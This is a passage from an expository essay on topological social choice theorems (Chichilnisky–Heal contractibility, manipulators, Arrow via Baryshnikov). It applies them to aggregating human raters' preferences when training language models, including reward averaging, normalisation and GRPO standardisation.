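The circle is a problem because it has a hole. Chichilnisky and Heal generalised this in 1983. Suppose the space of preferences $P$ is a path-connected parafinite CW complex. Then a continuous, anonymous and unanimous rule exists for every number of raters if and only if $P$ is contractible.

A CW complex is a space built in stages from points, line segments, discs, balls and their higher-dimensional counterparts. It is parafinite if it has finitely many of these pieces in each dimension, and path-connected if a continuous path within it joins any two of its points. *Topological Aggregation of Preferences* calls this a mild condition and lists polyhedra, manifolds and many infinite-dimensional spaces as examples. A space is contractible if it can be shrunk continuously within itself to a single point $x_0$, meaning there is a continuous map $h$ with $h(x,0) = x$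 and $h(x,1) = x_0$ for every $x$ in the space. Any convex set is contractible, because $h(x,t) = (1-t)x + t x_0$ moves each point along a straight line to $x_0$.

The easier half of the proof constructs a rule for a contractible space. If $P$ is convex, the rule is the ordinary mean. Otherwise, the mean may fall outside $P$, but it stays inside the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains $P$. The rule then applies a continuous map from the hull back to $P$ that leaves every point of $P$ where it is. Such a map exists when $P$ is contractible, and the resulting rule is continuous, anonymous and unanimous. For a circle, the hull is a disc, and pushing each point outwards to the edge gives the rescaled sum. This fails at the centre, where the mean of two opposed raters lies, and no continuous map from the disc to the circle leaves every point of the circle where it is.

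For the other half, Lauwers uses homotopy groups. The elements of the $k$th group are the different ways to map a $k$-dimensional sphere into $P$, where two ways count as the same if one can deform them into each other. When all the groups are trivial, the space has no holes. A rule $F$ for $n$ raters induces a map $F_*$ on these groups that respects addition. Unanimity and anonymity then give, for every element $g$,

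$$g = F_*(g,g,\dots,g) = n\,F_*(g,0,\dots,0).$$

Every element is therefore $n$ times an element of the group. For the circle, the first group is the whole numbers, and setting $g = 1$ gives the equation $1 = nd$ again.

If rules exist for every $n$, every element of every group is divisible by every positive whole number. Suppose $P$ has a hole, and consider the lowest dimension in which it has one. Finitely many elements generate the group for that dimension, because $P$ has finitely many pieces in each dimension. But a nontrivial group with finitely many generators can't have all its elements divisible by every positive whole number. In the group of whole numbers, for example, 1 isn't twice anything, and in a finite group with $m$ elements, $m$ times any element is zero, so no nonzero element is divisible by $m$. So $P$ has no holes, and a theorem that J. H. C. Whitehead proved in 1949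 then implies that $P$ is contractible.

This argument uses rules for many different numbers of raters, but a developer might need a rule only for a panel of one size. On a sphere, the degree proof excludes every $n$ above 1. In general, however, division by one number can work where division by all numbers can't. In arithmetic modulo 3, for example, 1 is twice 2, so the equation for two raters leads to no contradiction. Weinberger (2002), in *On the Topological Social Choice Problem*, proved that a rule for one panel size is enough to reach the conclusion for finite complexes, which are spaces built from finitely many cells. *A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains* (Fang, 2026) states the result in full: if a suitable rule exists for even one number of raters above 1, every connected component of the space is contractible. Weinberger also found spaces with holes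 that admit rules for any number of raters, but these need infinitely many cells. As Samaga (2018) explains in *On the homotopy type of choice spaces*, their holes follow the arithmetic of fractions, where division by $n$ is always possible.

The theorem appeared in mathematics before it appeared in economics. Lauwers notes that Beno Eckmann proved it for polyhedra in 1954, without mentioning social choice.

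### What contractibility means for raters

Suppose every rater thinks more bluntness and more length are both good, or at worst neutral. Their directions then lie between 0 and 90 degrees, a quarter of the circle that is contractible. The rescaled sum works well there. With two raters, when one rater's direction changes, the outcome turns by half that angle.

Economists have tried to interpret the condition more generally. Chichilnisky's *Intersecting families of sets and the topology of cones in economics* (1993) treats a space that can be deformed into a single preference as one with limited social diversity. Heal described the condition as limited agreement, since a circle becomes contractible once everyone agrees not to move in one particular direction. Lauwers doubts that this reading extends to every contractible space. A long spiral, for example, is contractible, but it is hard to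 say what people whose preferences form a spiral agree about.

The agreement can also be so slight that the resulting rule is useless. Suppose raters can hold any direction except exactly 270 degrees. A developer can then renumber the directions from 0 to 360, starting at the gap, and take the mean. This rule is continuous, anonymous and unanimous on what remains of the circle. But if two raters at 269 and 271 degrees both want shorter feedback, the outcome is 90 degrees on the original scale, which means longer feedback. If the second rater moves from 271 to 269, the outcome swings from 90 to 269. The rule is continuous only because no rater can cross the missing point. A developer who learns that the space of preferences is contractible therefore knows that some continuous rule exists, but not that any such rule avoids large swings or gives sensible outcomes.

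Crespo and Sánchez-Gabites (2017), in *Solving the Social Choice Problem Under Equality Constraints*, object that the theorem replaces one hard problem with another, because contractibility is difficult to check. They study a version in which each person names a favourite option, the rule selects an option, and equations define the set of options. If this set is bounded and infinite, then for almost all values of the constants in the equations no suitable rule exists. A rule can normally exist only if the last constraint takes its highest or lowest possible value given the others. For example, the points at height 0.5 on a sphere of radius 1 form a circle, for which no suitable rule exists. At height 1 the only option is the top of the sphere, so a rule exists because everyone must choose that point. A typical function on a bounded set reaches its maximum at just one point, so choosing an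 extreme value often leaves the group with a single option.

### The rater who can force any outcome

If a developer gives up anonymity but keeps a continuous and unanimous rule on a sphere, at least one rater can obtain any outcome, whatever the others report. The raters' degrees still add up to 1, so at least one of them isn't zero. A map that misses even one point of the sphere has degree 0, so a rater with a non-zero degree can reach every point. Lauwers calls such a person a manipulator, and there can be several. With three raters on a circle, for example, the rule that adds the first two angles and subtracts the third is continuous and unanimous, and each of the three can obtain any outcome.

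That rule is strange because it can give a direction outside the range of the raters' own. The Pareto condition forbids this by requiring the collective to prefer $a$ to $b$ whenever every rater does. As the previous section mentioned, a continuous rule on a sphere that satisfies this condition has exactly one manipulator. To prove this, suppose every rater except $k$ has direction $p$, while rater $k$'s direction varies. The Pareto condition keeps the outcome on the shorter arc between $p$ and rater $k$'s direction. As rater $k$'s direction approaches $-p$ from either side, the outcome stays on that side's half of the circle. By continuity, when rater $k$'s direction is $-p$, the outcome lies in both halves, so it is either $p$ or $-p$.

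When rater $k$ is at $-p$ and everyone else is at $p$, the outcome is either $-p$ or $p$. If it is $-p$, the outcome goes all the way round as rater $k$ does, so rater $k$'s degree is 1. If it is $p$, the outcome never reaches $-p$ as rater $k$ goes round, so the degree is 0. The degrees add up to 1, so exactly one rater has degree 1 and can force any outcome. That rater is the only manipulator, because none of the others can obtain $-p$ when everyone else is at $p$.

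Rater 1 is the manipulator in Lauwers's weighted rule. Suppose rater 2 reports 0 degrees and rater 1 wants 90. If rater 1 reports 90 honestly, the outcome is 67.5 degrees, but rater 1 can get exactly 90 by reporting about 105. Rater 2 doesn't have this power, because rater 2 can never pull the outcome more than 30 degrees away from the direction rater 1 reports.

Chichilnisky went further in 1982 by adding a condition called weak positive association. If the outcome is the exact opposite of one rater's preference, and all the other raters then adopt that opposite preference, the outcome must not become what the lone rater wanted. Under this condition, one can continuously deform any continuous Pareto rule on a sphere into a dictatorship by one particular rater (the rule is "homotopic" to a dictatorship). Lauwers shows that the condition is unnecessary with two raters, and reports that Gleb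 Koshevoy removed it on a circle for any number of raters.

The mathematician Donald Saari has cautioned against reading this to mean that the rater really is a dictator. In Lauwers's account, Saari describes this person as a dominant voter, whose role in deciding the outcome is large but not total. Even "dominant" can be misleading about everyday cases. Lauwers's weighted rule can be deformed into dictatorship by rater 1, but when the two raters are 10 degrees apart, the outcome lies about 9 degrees from rater 1 and 1 degree from rater 2. If the raters usually agree fairly closely, rater 2 decides nearly everything. Rater 1 has the advantage in sharp conflicts, or when willing to misreport.

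Deformability on its own is also very weak evidence of dictatorship. Lauwers points out that on a contractible space, every continuous rule can be deformed into every other. For example, suppose two raters have strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$ between $-1$ and $1$, and the rule takes their mean. The rules $(1-t)\frac{x_1+x_2}{2} + t x_1$ lead continuously from the mean at $t = 0$ to dictatorship by rater 1 at $t = 1$, and a similar path leads to dictatorship by rater 2. The mean is still not dictatorial, because it treats the two raters identically.

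On spheres it also matters how the rule is deformed, because the intermediate rules may violate the Pareto condition. The mathematician Yuliy Baryshnikov showed in 1994 that under Chichilnisky's extra condition, the deformation can be chosen so that every rule along it satisfies Pareto. But he also found a continuous Pareto rule for four raters on the ordinary sphere that cannot be deformed to a dictatorship in this way. He regarded this as a possibility result. The unique manipulator is a firmer finding than the homotopic dictator, because it describes what one rater can do under the rule in use.

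### The link with Arrow's theorem

The best-known result in social choice theory involves real dictators. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with at least three options, any rule that turns every possible profile of rankings into a collective ranking is a dictatorship if it satisfies the Pareto condition and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Independence requires the collective ranking of two options to depend only on how the raters rank those two. Arrow's proof doesn't use continuity or spheres, but Baryshnikov proved the same theorem in *Unifying impossibility theorems* (1993) with a technique close to Chichilnisky's.

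He started by turning a finite list of rankings into a geometric object. Take three kinds of feedback: blunt (A), gentle (B) and mixed (C). Draw a point for each of the six statements "A over B", "B over A", "A over C", and so on. For every complete ranking, fill in the triangle between the three statements that make it up. The ranking A, B, C, for example, fills the triangle between "A over B", "B over C" and "A over C". The six triangles form a ring. The three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" also form a loop, because each pair of them is compatible, but no ranking contains all three. That loop runs around the hole. With $k$ options, the object has the same kind of hole as the sphere $S^{k-2}$. (Fang obtains a sphere more directly by allowing ties. The six strict rankings of three options become arcs, and the six rankings with one tie become the points where the arcs meet.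 Total indifference is again left over.)

Here continuity follows from the independence condition instead of being assumed. Independence requires the same collective verdict on A and B for all profiles in which the raters split over that pair in the same way. We can build a similar object for profiles, with a point for each such split. The rule then sends points to points and triangles to triangles, so it is a continuous map and Baryshnikov could count turns.

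Rater $j$'s count depends on three features a profile can have: everyone prefers A to B, everyone prefers C to A, and only rater $j$ prefers B to C. No profile has all three, but any two can occur together, so the features form a loop among the profiles. Under the Pareto condition, the collective puts A over B and C over A. If it also puts B over C, the outcome goes once around the hole, so the count is 1, and rater $j$ has prevailed against everyone else on that pair. If it puts C over B, the three preferences form the ranking C, A, B, so their triangle is filled in and the count is 0. As in Chichilnisky's proof, the counts must add up to 1, so exactly one rater has a count of 1. Baryshnikov showed that this rater is a dictator in the ordinary sense, with no deformation involved.

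Arrow's and Chichilnisky's theorems share a method of proof but make different assumptions. Okura (2024), in *A topological proof of Terao's generalized Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, writes that Chichilnisky brought topology into the statement of the problem, while Baryshnikov used it only in the proof and left Arrow's theorem unchanged. According to Lauwers, Chichilnisky showed that neither continuity nor independence implies the other. A developer who doesn't care about independence can therefore ignore Arrow's theorem and still be constrained by Chichilnisky's.

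Baryshnikov's construction is the same whether or not a model allows people to hold cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) points out that such cycles appear only as boundaries of the object, not as parts of it. This could matter for comparison data, in which a single rater may have cyclic preferences.

Removing rankings can open the ring. If no rater puts the mixed answer, C, last, the triangles for A, B, C and B, A, C disappear. The other four form a strip, which is contractible, and Lauwers reports Baryshnikov's observation that rules satisfying Arrow's conditions then exist. With an odd number of raters, a majority vote on each pair always produces a consistent ranking without a dictator. This depends on raters tolerating the mixed answer. In the medical example, both camps might rank it last, and if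 the other four rankings also occur, the ring closes again.

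## Does the theorem apply to reward functions and trained policies?

Whether the theorem applies depends on whether the training pipeline keeps track of how large the differences in reward are. The impossibility requires a space with a hole. The scores that a reward model gives to answers form a space without one, and so do policies, provided the model may randomise. A hole appears when two reward functions count as the same because one is a stretched copy of the other, and some training methods do treat them that way. With three possible answers, the spaces look like this:

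| Space | Shape for three answers | Hole? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Ordinary three-dimensional space | No |
| Rewards, ignoring shifts | Plane | No |
| Rewards, ignoring shifts and positive scale | Circle, plus total indifference as a separate point | Yes |
| Rankings with ties, without total indifference | Circle | Yes |
| Rankings with ties, with total indifference | Disc | No |
| Policies that may randomise | Triangle | No |
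| Policies that always give one answer | Three separate points | No, but every change is a jump |

### Rewards with a scale

Suppose the possible answers about the short story are blunt, mixed and gentle. A reward function is then a list of three numbers. If every rater supplied such a list, the developer could average them:

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{n}(r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n).$$

Averaging the raters' scores is continuous, anonymous and unanimous. If no rater's score for any answer moves by more than $\varepsilon$, neither does the average. Adding the same number to every score changes neither the Bradley-Terry probabilities nor the trained policy, so the developer can require each rater's scores to add up to zero. Averaging still works under this requirement, because these lists of scores form a plane and their average stays in it.

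Averaging requires raters to use the same scale. If one rater scores from 0 to 100 and 99 opponents score from 0 to 1, the single rater wins by 100 to 99. The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* discusses the same problem for an AI that is supposed to serve everybody. (CEV, coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that such an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more.) The obvious method is to agree on a way to normalise each person's utilities and then add them up. Many people object because of "utility monsters", whose preferences are so intense that they outweigh everyone else's. The post defends this method with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, according to which any alternative can lead the AI to a choice that is bad for everyone. Even if that is right, it shows only that the developer should add utilities, not which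 scale to use.

Raters usually give comparisons rather than scores, so a reward model gets its scale from how consistently they choose. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, a rater who picks A over B 95 per cent of the time has a reward gap of about 3, and one who picks A 27 per cent of the time has a gap of about $-1$. Treating consistency as strength of preference is a questionable way to compare people, since a careful rater with a mild preference may be as consistent as a passionate one. The developer also has to decide whether to average the raters' gaps or pool their comparisons. Averaging the two gaps gives about 1, and a policy with $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that produces A and B equally often then produces A 73 per cent of the time. If the developer instead pools the comparisons and fits one gap, the policy produces A 61 per cent of the time. Both methods are continuous,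 so continuity doesn't help the developer choose between them.

### Rewards without a scale

A developer who distrusts these comparisons might ignore scale and use a reward function only to rank policies by expected reward. Then $r$ and $a + br$, with $b > 0$, are equivalent, because they put all policies in the same order. Economists call utilities of this kind von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. They represent a person's preferences over lotteries, and a policy that randomises is a lottery over answers.

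This equivalence no longer holds when training includes a KL penalty. The optimal policy depends on $r/\beta$, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Training on two reward functions that represent the same von Neumann–Morgenstern utility can therefore produce quite different models.

Chichilnisky (1983), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities and Cardinal Preferences*, proved that no aggregation rule is continuous, anonymous and unanimous for preferences that include intensities, if there are finitely many options, at least three, and utilities that differ only by a shift and a positive scale count as the same preference. Aggregating the numerical utilities themselves causes no topological difficulty.

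She picked one representative from each class of equivalent utilities by subtracting the lowest score and then dividing by the highest remaining one. For example, $(7, 5, 3)$ becomes $(4, 2, 0)$ and then $(1, 0.5, 0)$. Every rater who isn't indifferent between all the options ends up with at least one score of 0, at least one of 1, and the rest in between. With three options, these lists lie on six edges of a cube, which form a closed loop:

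$$(1,0,0) \to (1,1,0) \to (0,1,0) \to (0,1,1) \to (0,0,1) \to (1,0,1) \to (1,0,0).$$

With $n$ options they form a sphere of dimension $n-2$, so the degree argument from the previous section applies.

A totally indifferent rater's scores, such as $(5,5,5)$, become $(0,0,0)$ after the subtraction. Normalising them would mean dividing by zero, so Chichilnisky leaves them there. This point is isolated. Even the almost indifferent scores $(0.001,0,0)$ are normalised to $(1,0,0)$, at distance 1 from $(0,0,0)$. As a result, a continuous and unanimous rule can't declare a general tie unless at least one rater is totally indifferent. The profiles without such a rater form a single connected piece. Unanimity sends some of them to the sphere, so a continuous rule can't send any of the others to the isolated point.

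(With only two answers, the normalised utilities are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$. No rater can change their preference slightly, so majority rule counts as continuous in the classical sense. The theorem needs a third option.)

With infinitely many options, Chichilnisky found that suitable rules exist, because an infinite-dimensional sphere is contractible. One can map it continuously and reversibly onto a flat space, take the average there and map the result back. But she did not regard this as a robust way around the theorem, since each rule she constructed is the limit of rules for larger and larger finite sets of options, and those rules violate unanimity. In any case, a language model with a length limit has only finitely many possible replies. If it writes at most 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, it has about $10^{5000}$ full-length replies to choose from.

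The economists Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler had already proved an Arrow-style impossibility for utilities of this kind in 1977. Chichilnisky explains that their result also covers infinitely many options because they assumed independence of irrelevant alternatives, which effectively reduces the problem to one with finitely many.

### Where to put total indifference

Wu-Hsiung Huang (not Baigent's co-author) argued in *Is a continuous rational social aggregation impossible on continuum spaces?* (2009) that aggregation itself does not cause the discontinuity. He split Chichilnisky's kind of rule into two steps. The first, $U$, combines the raters' preferences into collective scores, and the second, $\pi$, keeps only the ranking that the scores imply. Huang proved that $U$ can be continuous and anonymous while putting one option above another whenever every rater does. For each rater, his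 construction scores an option by the size of the set of options the rater likes less, with a correction for large blocks of ties. It then averages the scores across raters. Raters don't have to report how strongly they prefer one option to another, but the method still fixes a common scale by convention.

The jump occurs in $\pi$, the step that turns scores into a ranking. Take the scores $f_k(x) = x/k$ for options $x$ between 0 and 1. The ranking is the same for every $k$, with higher $x$ always better. But as $k$ grows, the scores approach zero everywhere, and in the limit all options tie. RLHF needs only Huang's first step, because developers train on the scores and never have to turn them into a ranking.

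This helps only if total indifference is an acceptable outcome. Chichilnisky thought it wasn't. She pointed out that if a continuous rule for three voters can produce total indifference, it also does so for some trio with the rankings $xyz$, $zxy$ and $yzx$, the classic case in which majority preferences form a cycle. She didn't think declaring a tie among all the options solved that problem. Huang, by contrast, considers it natural for opposed preferences to cancel.

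For a trained model, Huang's argument is the stronger one. If all rewards are equal, the optimal policy is the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and if they are nearly equal, the optimal policy is close to it. Total indifference therefore describes a definite behaviour, even if the reference model behaves badly, and it belongs next to the weak preferences, where unnormalised scores put it.

According to Lauwers, Le Breton and Uriarte added total indifference to the space in a different way, by considering a notion of closeness in which its only neighbourhood is the entire space. Under this notion, the rescaled sum of arrows from the previous section is continuous, anonymous and unanimous if it returns total indifference whenever the arrows cancel exactly. It counts as continuous at an exact tie only because every possible outcome is defined as close to total indifference. The rule still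 behaves no more smoothly than before, since the outcome jumps from 89.5 to 270.5 degrees when the second rater moves from 179 to 181.

Greenfield and Zhang (2018), in *Null preference and the resolution of the topological social choice paradox*, developed the idea further, though they noted that Le Breton and Uriarte had rejected that topology. They proved that adding total indifference as a possible outcome makes the space of collective preferences contractible, and that this outcome occurs exactly when a profile is tied. When individual preferences form a sphere, the tied profiles have measure zero, so a randomly drawn profile is almost never tied. However, the large swings happen in profiles near a tie, which have positive probability.

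This escape is also no use for training, for a more basic reason. Suppose a developer wants the step from collective preferences to policies to be continuous too. Then all preferences in some neighbourhood of total indifference must lead to policies close to the one for total indifference, however strictly we define "close". The only neighbourhood of total indifference is the whole space, so every preference would have to lead to the same policy.

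A similar argument covers any method that ignores scale. Let $\pi(r)$ be the policy that a developer derives from rewards $r$, and suppose that multiplying all rewards by a positive number never changes it. If $\pi$ is continuous, then

$$\pi(r) = \pi(r/k) \to \pi(0) \quad \text{as } k \to \infty,$$

so every reward function produces the policy that belongs to zero rewards. Schenone (2020), in *Final topology for preference spaces*, uses this argument in a more general setting. He looked for a notion of closeness under which a function of preferences is continuous exactly when the corresponding function of utilities is. If the preferences include total indifference, only the trivial notion works, which cannot tell any two preferences apart. Without total indifference, the space is no longer trivial, but it still contains distinct preferences that have no separate neighbourhoods. Allowing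 only strict preferences removes that defect but leaves no continuous path between any two of them, so nobody could change their preferences slightly.

Optimising expected reward without a KL penalty ignores the scale of the rewards. It always favours the highest-scoring answer, however small its lead, so the resulting policy must jump somewhere as the rewards change.

### Rankings with ties

If raters rank a finite list of answers and may declare ties, the space of rankings again has a hole only when total indifference is excluded. Fang proved that, without total indifference, the rankings of $n$ answers form a sphere of dimension $n-2$. Including it turns the sphere into a cone, which is contractible. For three answers, the cone is a disc with total indifference at the centre and the twelve other rankings around the edge.

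Rankings are discrete, so Fang replaced continuity with a condition called face-monotonicity. If some raters weaken strict preferences into ties, the collective ranking may do the same, but it must not add or reverse a strict preference. Fang proved that, when total indifference is excluded, a unanimous, anonymous and face-monotonic rule can exist only if every connected piece of the space of rankings is contractible. The full set of rankings of three or more options therefore has no such rule.

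The Borda count, a familiar voting method, shows what can go wrong. With three options, each voter gives 2 points to their favourite, 1 to the next and 0 to the last, and tied options share their points. Fang's example has three voters with the rankings $abc$, $bca$ and $cab$. Every option gets 3 points, and a fixed tie-break produces the collective ranking $abc$. If the first voter instead declares $a$ and $b$ equal, the points are 2.5, 3.5 and 3, and the result is $bca$. A voter who is indifferent between $a$ and $b$ and wants both in the top two therefore does better by pretending to prefer $a$.

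If total indifference is an allowed result, a simple rule satisfies all three conditions for all rankings. It merges neighbouring places in each rater's ranking into ties, but only as far as needed to make all the rankings identical. Fang uses this rule for the case in which everyone puts the same option last. However, it produces ties very easily. If 999 raters rank the answers blunt, mixed, gentle and one ranks them in the opposite order, the result is total indifference. The rule can also produce a tie between options that all raters rank in the same order. The rankings $abc$ and $bca$ lead to total indifference, although both put $b$ above $c$.

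### Restricting what raters may prefer

A developer can also get rid of the hole by working on a topic where some preferences don't occur. Chichilnisky and Heal's *Necessary and sufficient conditions for a resolution of the social choice paradox* (1983) presents contractibility as a generalisation of older restrictions under which majority voting works. The best known is single-peakedness, which means that the options lie on a line, every rater has a favourite spot or stretch, and options get no better as one moves away from it in either direction.

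Bluntness of feedback might fit this description. For blunt, mixed and gentle answers, nine of the twelve rankings in Fang's circle are single-peaked. They form an arc from "blunt best, the others tied" to "gentle best, the others tied". Fang numbers these rankings from 1 to 9 and takes the median of the raters' positions. With an even number of raters, the rule adds one artificial vote at 5, the position for "mixed best, the others tied". This rule is unanimous, anonymous and face-monotonic for any number of raters. With more than three answers, the space is still contractible, but Fang leaves open whether a suitable rule always exists.

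This rule, like the median of raters' strengths, can let one rater out of 101 reverse the ranking, for example from blunt, mixed, gentle to gentle, mixed, blunt.

It's also hard to guarantee that real data are single-peaked. Some raters may rank the mixed answer last because it seems evasive, and others will do so by mistake. The developer must then discard or correct their judgments, or use a rule that works for all rankings.

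### Policies that may randomise

A policy for three answers is a list of three probabilities that add up to 1, so the set of all policies is a triangle whose corners are the policies that always give the same answer. The set is convex because a mixture of two policies is also a policy. If each rater named an ideal policy, the developer could take the plain average. This rule is continuous, anonymous and unanimous, and if one of $n$ raters changes their mind, the result moves by at most $1/n$ in total variation distance.

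(The policies that a particular neural network can represent need not form a convex set, and averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't average their behaviour. A developer can still produce the mixture exactly by training several models and choosing one at random for each reply.)

Without randomisation, a unanimous policy must jump. Suppose every rater's strength of preference moves gradually from $+1$ (strongly preferring A) to $-1$ (strongly preferring B). A unanimous policy that always gives one answer starts at A and ends at B, so it has to switch at some point. This argument doesn't need anonymity. The same problem arises if a developer trains a policy that changes smoothly but sets the deployed model to give only its most probable answer.

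Averaging policies and averaging rewards can give very different results. Suppose one rater scores the blunt, mixed and gentle answers 1, 0.9 and 0, and another scores them 0, 0.9 and 1. The average rewards are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a uniform reference, the policy trained on these averages gives the mixed answer 96 per cent of the time. If the developer trains a separate policy for each rater and averages the two policies, the mixed answer appears only 27 per cent of the time, and most users get an answer that one rater scored 0. Averaging policies avoids comparing the raters' reward scales directly, but it can miss a compromise that nearly satisfies everyone.

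### How rescaling brings the jump back

Although raw rewards cause no topological difficulty, developers don't always train on raw rewards. They may standardise the scores first, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation:

$$\tilde r(y) = \frac{r(y) - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}.$$

Suppose a developer standardises the scores separately for each prompt, and a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, with fitted gap $\Delta = \log(p/(1-p))$. Subtracting the mean leaves scores of $\Delta/2$ and $-\Delta/2$, which have a standard deviation of $|\Delta|/2$. Dividing by the standard deviation gives scores of $+1$ and $-1$, whatever the size of the gap, so the standardised gap is $+2$ if $p$ is above one half and $-2$ if it is below.

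With $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference, the probability of A jumps at $p = \tfrac12$ from $\sigma(-2)$, about 12 per cent, to $\sigma(2)$, about 88 per cent. Without standardisation, the probability of A would be $p$. Standardising also hides the size of the majority, since the model gives A about 88 per cent of the time whether 51 or 99 per cent of raters prefer it.

This example illustrates the mechanism and doesn't describe any particular developer's system. If the standard deviation is calculated with $n-1$ instead of $n$, the standardised gap is $\sqrt2$ and the probability of A jumps from about 20 to 80 per cent. A developer may also add a small number $\varepsilon$ to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. The policy is then continuous, but its slope at $p = \tfrac12$ is $1/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a rise in $p$ from 0.499 to 0.501 moves the probability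 of A from about 42 to 58 per cent. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, no realistic panel could distinguish the result from a jump.

Chichilnisky's theorem needs at least three options, so a three-answer example is closer to it. Suppose one rater scores the blunt, mixed and gentle answers $1$, $0$ and $-1$, and another scores them $-1$, $0.01$ and $1$. Their scores for the blunt and gentle answers cancel out, so the averages are $0$, $0.005$ and $0$. After standardisation, these become about $-0.71$, $1.41$ and $-0.71$, so with $\beta = 1$ the model gives the mixed answer 81 per cent of the time. If the second rater's score for the mixed answer drops from $0.01$ to $-0.01$, the standardised scores change sign, and the model gives the mixed answer 6 per cent of the time. Without standardisation, the same drop would change the mixed answer's share from 33.4 to 33.2 per cent.

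As before, scores for $n$ answers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 form a sphere of dimension $n-2$. This fits Crespo and Sánchez-Gabites's general finding that there is usually no suitable rule when the options must satisfy an equation. An upper limit on the standard deviation causes much less trouble, because scores with mean 0 and a standard deviation of at most 1 form a solid ball, which is convex. A developer could shrink the scores when their standard deviation exceeds 1 and leave them unchanged otherwise. In the two-answer example, the probability of A would then equal $p$ when $p$ is between 12 and 88 per cent and stay constant outside that range.

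Standardisation within a prompt does occur in practice. Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train models such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, samples a group of answers to the same prompt, scores them, and standardises the scores within the group. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) analyses how this method aggregates preferences and shows that with groups of two it relies on pairwise comparisons, much like other methods that learn from such feedback. This is because, as in the example above, the better of two answers gets $+1$ and the worse gets $-1$, however close their scores are.

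They also showed that GRPO's penalty is essentially the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, with the two policies in the opposite order from the usual formula. This makes it possible to work out the two-answer case for very large groups. Let $q$ be the probability of A, let the reference be uniform, and suppose A has the higher reward. A share $q$ of the group then consists of A, so the standardised gap is $1/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. Training settles where this gap balances the penalty for moving a little more probability from B to A:

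$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}} = \frac{\beta}{2}\left(\frac{1}{1-q} - \frac{1}{q}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\beta^2}}\right).$$

The model's behaviour no longer depends on the size of the reward gap. With $\beta = 1$, the model gives A 85 per cent of the time if A's reward is higher and 15 per cent if it is lower. With $\beta = 0.1$, the figures are 99.8 and 0.2 per cent.

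Such jumps are rarer in real training than you would expect from these numbers. Most prompts have many possible answers, and the jump occurs only if all the answers in the group have nearly the same reward. If the other answers' scores are widely spread, the standard deviation stays well above zero, and the gap between A and B can pass smoothly through zero. The danger is greatest when a model has already narrowed its replies to a few that score almost equally. A developer who uses one standard deviation for the whole dataset also avoids the problem, because a tie on one prompt hardly affects the overall spread.

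The other feature is noise in the rewards. Suppose a randomly chosen rater judges each pair, and the developer standardises that rater's scores before averaging over many pairs. A then gets $+1$ with probability $p$ and $-1$ otherwise, so the average gap is $2(2p-1)$. With the usual KL penalty, $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference, the probability of A still runs from 12 to 88 per cent, but it now rises gradually with $p$, with a slope of at most 1. Averaging after rescaling removes the jump when a few raters switch preference. The jump remains if all raters are nearly indifferent and switch together, because rescaling turns each tiny preference into a full-sized one.

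Vojnovic and Yun also analyse a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by its standard deviation. In that version, the gap between A and B keeps its original size and passes smoothly through zero. But prompts with widely spread rewards then have more influence on training than prompts whose answers all score about the same.

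## How can continuity be defined for a finite number of raters?

When finitely many raters rank finitely many answers, different profiles (lists of every rater's ranking) can't be arbitrarily close, so every rule is continuous in the usual sense. For example, if 1,001 raters each rank a blunt, a mixed and a gentle answer without ties, there are $6^{1001}$ possible profiles. Majority rule is continuous on these profiles, but so is an absurd rule that gives blunt feedback whenever an odd number of raters want it.

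A useful substitute for continuity has to limit how far the outcome moves at each step, because a single step can move it a long way. *Robust Committee Voting, or The Other Side of Representation* (Kehne, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Sornat, 2025) mentions that proportional approval voting, a well-known way to elect committees, can replace the whole committee when one voter approves one more candidate. The paper distinguishes between changing a single approval and changing a voter's entire ballot. A limit for raters could likewise apply to one judgment or to all of a rater's judgments. If each rater judges 50 pairs, a rule that limits the effect of one judgment to 0.001 may still let one rater move the outcome by 0.05.

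### Closer profiles, closer outcomes

In 1987 Baigent proposed a substitute called proximity preservation, which compares changes with each other and needs no numerical limit. For any profiles $P$, $Q$ and $R$,

$$d_n(P,Q) < d_n(P,R) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad D(F(P),F(Q)) \le D(F(P),F(R)),$$

where $d_n$ adds up how far each rater's preference has moved and $D$ measures distance between outcomes. A smaller change in the profile must never move the outcome further than a larger one does.

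No anonymous and unanimous rule can satisfy this condition. Suppose Ann ranks the answers in the order blunt, mixed, gentle, and Ben ranks them in the reverse order. They disagree on all three pairs, so the distance between their rankings is 3.

1. If Ann and Ben exchange rankings, each moves by 3 and the profile moves by 6. Anonymity keeps the outcome the same.
2. If only Ben changes, adopting Ann's ranking, the profile moves by 3. The outcome may not move further than it did in the exchange, so it doesn't move at all. Both raters now agree, and unanimity makes Ann's ranking the outcome. It must therefore have been the outcome at the start.
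3. If only Ann changes, adopting Ben's ranking, the same reasoning shows that Ben's ranking was the outcome at the start, which is a contradiction.

The argument extends to any larger panel on which some raters hold Ann's ranking and the rest hold Ben's. Exchanging one rater of each kind changes nothing, so one rater switching rankings can't change the outcome either. We can then convert the whole panel from Ann's ranking to Ben's, one rater at a time, without changing the outcome.

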